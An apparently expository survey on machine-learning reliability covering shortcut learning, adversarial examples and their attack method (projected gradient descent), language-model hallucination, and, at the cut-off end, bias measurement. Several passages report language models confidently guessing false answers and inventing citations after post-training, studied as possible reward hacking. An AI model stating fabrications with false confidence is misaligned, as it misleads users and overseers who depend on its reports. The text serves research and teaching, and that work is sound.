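A learner that used both cues might do no better than one restricted to a single cue. In a picture of a camel shape on grass, the background favours "cow" by 19 to 1 and the shape favours "camel" by 9 to 1. If the cues err independently, Bayes' rule gives odds of 19 to 9 for "cow". An ideal learner would be only 68% confident in that answer, but it would still follow the background whenever the cues disagreed. With these cues and training images, it would therefore also score 5% on the reversed images.

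More images of the same kind would not help, because the background would still be right in 95% of them. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcuts persist even when developers enlarge a data set by several orders of magnitude. Varied images help, even when they are a small share of the data. If a share $m$ of the images have random backgrounds, the background is right in $0.95(1-m) + 0.5m$ of cases, which drops below 90% once $m$ exceeds one ninth. A one-cue learner would then switch to shape. A real network combines many cues, so its behaviour would change more gradually.

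As with the cipher decoder, developers could also train the network to use the better evidence, shape, more accurately. If it identified the animal correctly from shape 97% of the time, it would rely on shape even for the original images and lose no accuracy on them.

Image classifiers often rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos and colleagues gave standard networks a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, and the networks classified it as an elephant. Texture is a good cue in ordinary photographs because an object's texture and shape usually indicate the same class.

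### Changes too small to see

People who check a network's work can see cues such as grass and elephant skin, but they often can't see the changes in an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a famous case in which a network labelled a photo of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change to the photo. Other attacks are visible but look harmless. Glasses with a printed pattern made face-recognition software mistake a 40-year-old man for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

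Attackers usually find these changes with the same mathematics that trains the network, but they adjust the image's pixels instead of the network's internal numbers. An attacker calculates how to change each pixel to make a chosen wrong answer more probable, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats, keeping the total change below a set limit. This method is called projected gradient descent.

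Images that fool one network often fool others that were trained separately, and often produce the same wrong answer. Researchers first suspected that each network had its own quirks, perhaps from overfitting, but then an image that fools one network should rarely fool another.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation. Photographs contain patterns that are too faint for people to notice but that help to predict what the photograph shows. Networks trained only for accuracy will use them, and different networks will find the same ones. To make this precise, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, with an average of zero. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

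$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful on normal images but loses its value under attack, because a small change can reverse it.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

If this explanation is right, the invisible changes in adversarial examples should contain real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on photos in which only these changes matched the labels. They took an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and slightly altered every training photo so that the classifier assigned it to a different class. They then relabeled each photo with that class. For example, a photo that still looked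 like a dog to people, but that the classifier now classified as a frog, was labeled "frog". They trained another network from scratch on these photos and tested it on normal photos with the correct labels.

In one version, the researchers chose the new label at random. In the other, they gave each class the label of the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". They repeated both versions with larger photos of nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

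| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photos | Accuracy on normal ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most surprising because the network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%. A network that learned from what people can see in those pictures would call every normal dog a frog and get almost everything wrong, so this one must have learned what frogs look like from the invisible changes to pictures of dogs.

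The result suggests that adversarial examples exploit at least some patterns that hold beyond one training sample. Patterns that appeared in that sample only by chance would not help a new network classify photos it had never seen.

### Objections and replies

The journal Distill published several responses to the experiment, together with a reply from the original team. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations carried faint traces of robust features. He trained a simple linear model that could use only robust features. After training on the randomly labelled set, it classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 photos correctly, so some of the 63.3% accuracy reported for that version probably comes from such traces. After training on the set with next-class labels, it classified only 6.8% correctly, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the evidence from the next-class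 version was sound.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial changes can also fool a network without containing anything useful about the classes. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same photos, still gave the right answer. The resulting images fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images made with the usual method. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his images, the network that learned from them got just 2.5% of normal photos right.

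His replication with the usual attack was also less clear-cut than the original result. When he limited how far any single pixel could change, the new network classified 23.7% of normal photos correctly, but for 40.4% it gave the answer that follows from the visible content, such as "frog" for a dog. When he limited the total change instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Whether a network learns more from the faint patterns or the visible ones seems to depend on the details of the attack.

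Nakkiran added an artificial task that he thought had no non-robust features. The images were all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule solves this task even when the images are changed greatly. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it reproduced nearly all of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, tiny alterations changed its answer on almost every test image. Here the vulnerability came from overfitting, and stopping the training early produced a robust network.

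Another response, by Eric Wallace, suggested that the relabelled pictures might simply pass on what the first classifier had learned, a process called distillation. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description but don't see it as an objection. The experiment works even when the new network has a different architecture, so the pictures must be passing on the first network's features rather than its numerical weights. The new network succeeds on normal photos only because those features are good.

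Engstrom and colleagues reply to Nakkiran that fixing flaws such as overfitting will not eliminate adversarial examples, because a flawless network trained for accuracy would still use the non-robust features. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data set alone is responsible. Their claim is narrower than their original title suggests, and the relabelling experiment supports it well.

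### What robustness costs

The most successful defence has been adversarial training, in which developers attack the network at each training step and then train it to give the right answers on the altered images. The table shows Ilyas and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The limit of 0.5 on the attacker's changes is so small that, if the changes were spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, each value would change by less than 1% of its range.

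| Training | Normal photos | Attacks up to 0.25 | Attacks up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on filtered images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

Adversarial training removed most of the errors on attacked images but added about four and a half errors per hundred normal photos. It also takes longer, because every training step needs new attacks, and it may require more data.

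For the bottom row, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on these images in the standard way was fairly robust, even though its training included no attacks. This suggests that developers can reduce the vulnerability by changing only the training data. However, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found much less robustness when they tested such networks with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, so the figures in that row may overstate robustness.

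Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and they prove it for a simple task. For example, a learner might have to tell cats from dogs using one strong cue, which is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak cues. Each weak cue is a number that averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak cue is right about 51% of the time, but the noise nearly cancels out in the average of all 10,000, which is right 99.9% of the time.

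Now suppose an attacker shifts every weak cue by 0.06 in the wrong direction. This shift is tiny compared with the noise, but it changes the average for a cat to −0.03, the usual average for a dog. The learner that relied on the average is then right 0.1% of the time.

A cleverer learner can't escape this. Take a hundred cats and a hundred dogs. The strong cue is wrong for five of the dogs, so these five have a strong cue that indicates "cat" and weak cues that indicate "dog". If an attacker alters the weak cues of all the cats, 95 of them will have the same combination. No learner can distinguish those 95 cats from the five dogs. If it calls a fifth of such animals cats, it gets one of the five dogs wrong and 19 of the 95 cats right. A learner with 99% accuracy on normal animals can therefore have at most 19% under attack. In general, if the strong cue is right with probability $p$ and the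 learner's error on normal inputs is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A learner that ignores the weak cues is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Which learner is better depends on whether anyone will attack it. Unlimited data would not remove this tradeoff, because the most accurate learner for normal inputs has to use the weak cues.

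The proof applies to a task that Tsipras and colleagues designed to have this conflict, and real photographs may be different. People seem to recognise animals both accurately and robustly, though Tsipras and colleagues note that networks have beaten people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using cues that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which one rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training settles on one that is accurate but not robust. In that task, adversarial training does not reduce accuracy. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, networks with few training images became more accurate on normal images after adversarial training, most clearly on handwritten digits. With more images, the gain shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

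Experiments on larger networks also suggested a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to a formula fitted to the results, the pixel change needed to fool a classifier shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. One suggested reason is that a network must be sensitive to fine detail to distinguish similar dog breeds.

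These percentages come from networks built in 2018 and 2019, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much accuracy would be lost by making a model robust today. Researchers still describe the conflict between robustness and accuracy as unresolved. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) states that discouraging shortcuts often lowers accuracy in the training environment. It recommends that models rely on the causes of an outcome, which remain predictive when circumstances change. This recommendation describes a goal and isn't evidence that a method achieves it.

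Adversarial training also covers only the changes developers include in it. Engstrom and colleagues agree with their critics that tiny pixel changes are a small part of what a model should withstand. A network that withstands these changes may still mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

### Real patterns or artefacts?

If non-robust features predict the right answer, people may be missing something, and Buckner takes this possibility seriously. He connects it to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain date and blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald is also grue, and the puzzle is why we expect later emeralds to be green rather than blue. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that had been useful to our ancestors. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting our own categories but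 doesn't show that no others would work. A network with a different history might find equally reliable patterns that we can't perceive. Similarly, many birds see colours we can't, so plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to another bird.

Buckner's example from science is protein folding. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein shapes better than the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that its success may depend on patterns spread across the whole molecule that no person can grasp.

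Some patterns help predict a thing without being features of it. Buckner calls these patterns artefacts. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light, but the camera produces the flare. Buckner also used to get a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a particular forest on a sunny day. The jagged shape he saw predicted the forest, but it wasn't a property of the forest.

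He suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real patterns. Researchers can look for the cause of a pattern. If it comes from a setting of the network, such as how the network steps across an image, the pattern is probably an artefact. They can also check whether very different learning methods find the same pattern. Finally, they can intervene and see what changes. Migraine medicine, for example, would remove the jagged shape but leave the forest as it was. Similarly, if changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, the pattern would be real.

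Li and colleagues made images that contained only non-robust features and used different methods to train several kinds of network on them. Most of the networks learned without labels, for instance by restoring pictures covered in noise, and a simple classifier then used what they had learned. On a dataset with 200 classes, a network trained with labels kept 65% of the accuracy it reached with normal images. A network trained to remove noise kept 14%, and one trained to match altered copies of the same picture kept 7%. With robust features, all three kept between 78% and 88%.

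Non-robust features are of little use to methods that don't learn from labels, which counts against the view that these features are real patterns in the world. This evidence isn't decisive, because Li and colleagues extracted the features from a network trained with labels, and a method that learns differently might depend on other faint patterns. The features also carry over between architectures, which supports the view that they are real.

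Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples result from superposition, which would make many of these patterns artefacts. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap normally does little harm because few features are active at once. Suppose, however, that fifty features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by just 0.1 adds $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ to "gibbon", although nothing in the picture resembles a gibbon. Superposition would also explain the loss of accuracy, since a network that reduces the overlap has room for fewer features.

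Among small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, but the results also suggested that robust versions had less of it. Nobody can yet control how much superposition a real network has, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust. They wrote in 2025 that researchers still did not agree on what explains adversarial examples.

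## Why do language models state falsehoods, and how much of this can training remove?

When asked for an obscure person's birthday, a language model often makes up a date. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. Unlike a network that mistakes a camel for a cow in a photo, the language model doesn't have the evidence in its input and must rely on what it learned in training.

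Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The error is systematic even though the dates varied, because the model answered each time when it should have abstained. Averaging more attempts would not have helped, since none of the guesses was based on any information.

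They prove, under stated assumptions, that pretraining makes a base model produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They also argue, without a proof, that the usual way of scoring answers then gives developers an incentive not to train the model to abstain.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues relate generating statements to judging whether a statement is valid. They show that if a calibrated base model is bad at judging, it must also be bad at generating.

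Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and a source of text mentions everyone's birthday equally often and always correctly. A base model trained on a sample of this text has seen everyone's name, but the birthdays of only 800 people. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements that pair a person with a birthday, and 364,000 false ones.

An ideal base model gives each of the 800 birthdays it has learned a probability of 1/1,000, the same as in the text. It also gives each of the other 200 people 1/1,000, but has to spread this over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000. A fifth of the statements the model generates are about these 200 people, and nearly all of those are false, so its error rate is 19.9%.

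Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements. In the town, the threshold is 1/364,000, so the judge accepts the 800 learned birthdays and rejects everything else. Half of the test statements are true ones from the text, and half are false ones picked at random. The judge wrongly rejects a fifth of the true statements and accepts none of the false ones, so it is wrong on 10% of the test.

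The bound connects the two error rates:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of true statements, and $\delta$ is the difference between the shares of the text and of the model's output that lie above the threshold. In the town, both shares are 80%, so $\delta$ is zero and the bound is $0.2 - 0.003 = 19.7\%$, just under the actual error rate.

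The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$. That statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

Suppose the judge rejects true statements that make up a fifth of the text, and so a tenth of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, statements below the threshold also make up a fifth of the model's output. Each of these statements has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the true ones make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, a small part of that fifth. The rest of the fifth must be false.

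### How much depends on calibration

Some of the proof's assumptions favour the model, such as that its training text contains no falsehoods. Real text does contain them, and models learn to repeat them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The proof doesn't depend on the transformer architecture or on predicting one word at a time. The bound is useful only when false statements far outnumber true ones. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which makes $|V|/|E|$ too large, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple-choice questions.

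Calibration is the most important assumption. A model could avoid every error by generating statements only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned. All of its output would then lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of the text, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer rule out an error rate of zero.

Pretraining penalises such a model heavily. The penalty is logarithmic, so it is infinite for a model that gives zero probability to a fifth of the statements in the text. Kalai and colleagues also show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the penalty changes when one scales the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down. If $\delta$ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the penalty, so a well-trained model should end up with a small $\delta$. This argument concerns the penalty on the whole source of text, since a model could get a very low penalty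 on the training sample alone by memorising it. In practice, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and outputs "I don't know" for all others, never states a falsehood. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites proofs that no computer program can learn every truth. These proofs don't contradict Kalai and colleagues' conclusion, because a program that can't learn an answer can still abstain.

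### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list the birthdays missing from a real training text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate their share. The share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. For example, if a birdwatcher has seen a hundred birds, and twenty of them belonged to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

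*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this to facts in training text, and the 2025 paper extended it to questions and to models that can abstain. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the text are of birthdays mentioned only once, then about 20% of new mentions will be of birthdays that aren't in the text. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong if each birthday comes up as often in the questions as in the text.

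The bound concerns errors on birthdays that never appeared in the training data. A model could memorise all the birthdays that appeared once, which are used only to estimate how many never appeared. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model need not have an error rate much above the bound. Their example is a model that memorises every birthday in the training data and picks dates at random for the rest.

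For birthdays, the full theorem guarantees with a probability of at least 99% that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of mentions that occur once and $N$ is the number of training examples. With $s = 20\%$, $\delta = 0$ and a hundred million examples, the guaranteed error rate is 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, and with ten thousand the third term alone exceeds 0.9, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

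The third term allows for bad luck in sampling, so real error rates may follow $s$ more closely than the guarantee suggests. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which the share of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once.

*Innovation* (2026) examines a weakness in the 2023 version, whose correction term grows with the number of training documents. For a large enough collection, the bound becomes trivial unless one also assumes, roughly, that no unseen statement is much more likely to appear than any other. In the 2025 version the correction shrinks as the data grow, but only because Kalai and colleagues assume that every correct answer is random and independent of the others. This is nearly true of birthdays, but a model could guess birthplaces better than chance because a person's surname is evidence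 of where they were probably born.

Miao and Kearns also tested whether giving up calibration reduces errors. They gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate. Training can thus remove some falsehoods without any new information by making a model stick to familiar statements, but the model then predicts the text as a whole less well.

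### Counting letters

Language models sometimes give false answers even when the question contains all the information needed. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters.

DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, spelled the word out, checked each letter and got the right answer. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, and infer that the other model erred mainly because it was badly suited to the task. They note that unusual questions may also have contributed. If they are right, better training removes this error completely. Training on the town's text, however extensive, would still not reveal the 200 missing birthdays.

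A limit in a model's design can make such errors unavoidable for that model. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether to supply "her" or "his" in "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", because the previous two words are "out of" in both. It makes the same predictions for both sentences, so on average it errs at least half the time across the two. Training on more text would not help, but a model that also uses earlier words can get both right.

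Other answers follow from the question, but no practical computation can find them. A shift cipher is easy to decode, but modern encryption is designed so that nobody can recover the message without the key in a reasonable time. A model asked to do so should abstain, since it can do no better.

### Why post-training keeps the guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it hasn't learned the answer. Kalai and colleagues think benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, and even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses graded marks, but its rubric may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains false statements.

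If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, an answer with probability $c$ of being right scores $c - (1-c)k$ on average. This is above zero only when $c > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 3 points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point lost per error | 3 points lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
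| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They want this in the established benchmarks because developers can ignore a few separate hallucination tests. They want the threshold stated so that a model can adjust to each one. If it were hidden, developers would have to choose between more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

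*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, uses the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. The last two columns show the summary's figures with penalties applied.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, 1 point lost per error | Score, 3 points lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
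| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher if only accuracy counts, although it made almost three times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was also wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, and with either penalty it would have scored better by abstaining every time.

In the town example, ignorance and guessing have different remedies. Suppose a public register lists 150 of the 200 missing birthdays, and someone asks the model about all 1,000 people.

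| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| More training on the same text | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Training that penalises errors | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Access to the register | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Both penalties and the register | 950 | 0 | 50 |

Penalties stop the model from guessing but don't supply the facts it lacks. The register supplies some of them, just as a barometer would give more information to the forecaster who relies on clouds, but the model still guesses when the register has no entry.

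### Can a model tell what it has learned?

The rows with penalties assume that the model can perfectly separate the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't. Yona and colleagues doubt that real models can. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

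Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In published tests on factual questions, Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a value of 0.71 that was wrong a quarter of the time. It had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. At 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or more.

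This limits what better scoring can achieve, but it doesn't refute the incentive explanation. A penalty for wrong answers makes a model answer less often and make fewer errors. How many right answers it loses depends on how well it can tell them from wrong ones. According to OpenAI's summary, a small model can find it easier to detect its limits, since one that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori. But that case is unusually easy, since a model that has learned some Māori has to separate its good answers from its bad ones.

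Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer and express doubt where they are unsure, just as a doctor's guess is still useful if the doctor says it is a guess. They ask only that the stated doubt match how often the model gives conflicting answers, which doesn't require the model to detect its errors. The model would still state a falsehood with certainty if it consistently gave that answer, and only better knowledge can fix that.

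### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

Developers use benchmarks to test models, not to train them, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that benchmarks don't directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks could cause them indirectly if developers prefer training methods that raise benchmark scores. The link is more direct in reasoning models, because developers often use the same right-or-wrong scoring rule as the training reward. The argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues report no experiment that tests it.

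Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested one version of it. He gave 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to models with 8 to 72 billion parameters at different stages of training. Some questions called for well-known sources, some called for obscure ones, and some had no correct source. Models invented citations in 4.8% of cases before post-training and 56.7% after. The low rate before post-training doesn't contradict the theorem, since a base model may continue the text without citing anything.

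Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent sources only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions. He also predicted that, if training rewards invention, the rise in invented sources would be concentrated where the incentive to invent is strongest. He registered this second prediction in advance, and it failed. With twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect, but a repeat with fifteen models had an 83% chance and also didn't detect it.

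Asking for citations had a clearer effect, raising the rate of invented citations by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. A request for a longer answer did not explain this. Naboulsi also trained a simple program to choose between answers by surface features, such as the number of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time.

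These results fit the incentive explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that post-trained models do what users ask and users asked for citations. Naboulsi himself concludes that the incentive explanation is unproven, and that proving it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran an experiment of that kind, though on stated confidence instead of citations. They trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B only to give answers, with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and asked it for its confidence only when they tested it. They trained another version to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer, and gave it the reward

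$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it earns 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, or −0.4 on average. If it states 30%, it earns 0.09 on average, the most it can earn with any stated confidence. In general, the best confidence to state for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $q = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

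Some penalties for bad forecasts lack this second property. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence would score $0.3 - 0.61 = -0.31$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0, so the model could gain by giving answers it was sure were false.

The training questions required combining facts from two paragraphs, and Damani and colleagues had removed one or both from two thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The right half of the table gives averages over six other sets of questions.

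| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The model trained with the usual reward stated nearly 100% confidence in everything, as shown by its calibration error, which equals its share of wrong answers. It was still better calibrated than the base model on this task because it was right more often. On the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the usual reward made calibration worse.

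This is good evidence that training with a different reward can correct much of a model's overconfidence, though part of the gain may come from practice in stating confidence, which the version with the usual reward did not get. The correction carried over only partly to new tasks, where a gap of 0.21 remained. Discrimination improved less than calibration. On the training task it reached 0.69, compared with 0.50 under the usual reward. Yona and colleagues' simulated model, with discrimination in that range, had to withhold half of its right answers. Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of rewards and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

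### Looking the answer up

A model that can search the web or a database no longer depends on what it memorised, but it can still state falsehoods. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that search a case-law database before answering. A search can return the wrong case or nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring then still rewards guessing. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounted letters.

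Yona and colleagues add that a model must be able to estimate its own uncertainty to use search well. Otherwise it has no basis for deciding when to search, or whether to rely on a retrieved page that conflicts with what it learned in training. They cite several studies in which search agents searched far more often than necessary. A low error rate in a system with search may also hide this weakness until the search fails.

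### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that deducts one point for an error and nothing for an abstention. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Scores have since risen a great deal, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 44.

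In October 2026, the company behind the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not directly comparable with older ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the scores on the revised set. The table compares its leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with the most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published ones, and all are rounded.

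| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score, 1 point lost per error | Score, 3 points lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

The ranking depends on the penalty for errors. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first if there is no penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first if each error loses a point or more. The penalty also mattered in an earlier version of the ranking, where GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a score of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrong.

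Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. The rate is roughly 70% for Claude Fable 5.1, although the model was wrong on only 22% of all questions, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can get a low rate by declining almost everything it can't answer, however little it has learned. In an earlier edition, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

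Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 93% of the questions it tried, compared with about 76% for Claude Fable 5.1. It may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may only be more cautious. To find out, a tester would have to make it answer the 37% of questions it did not answer. If nearly all of those answers were wrong, declining lost very few right answers, but if half were right, declining lost almost a quarter of the right answers it could have given.

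## Do newer language models still show the biases found in people?

To detect a cognitive bias, testers put the same question to a model twice, change only a detail that should not affect the answer, and compare the answers. They can use this method even when there is no correct answer to look up. An invented birthday can be checked against a register, but there is no such record of how many months a shoplifter should spend in prison. Although reasonable judges disagree about the sentence, they would agree that a roll of the dice should not affect it.

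### Measuring a bias

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, ran the dice experiment on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a set of options instead of text. They described a shoplifting case, mentioned the sum of two dice, and asked for a sentence between three and nine months. The average sentence was 6.248 months when the dice summed to 3 and 6.550 months when they summed to 9. This is anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls an estimate towards it. Each average comes from 500 responses, so chance can hardly explain the difference.

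To compare questions that use different scales, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, divides the shift by the length of the scale:

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}.$$

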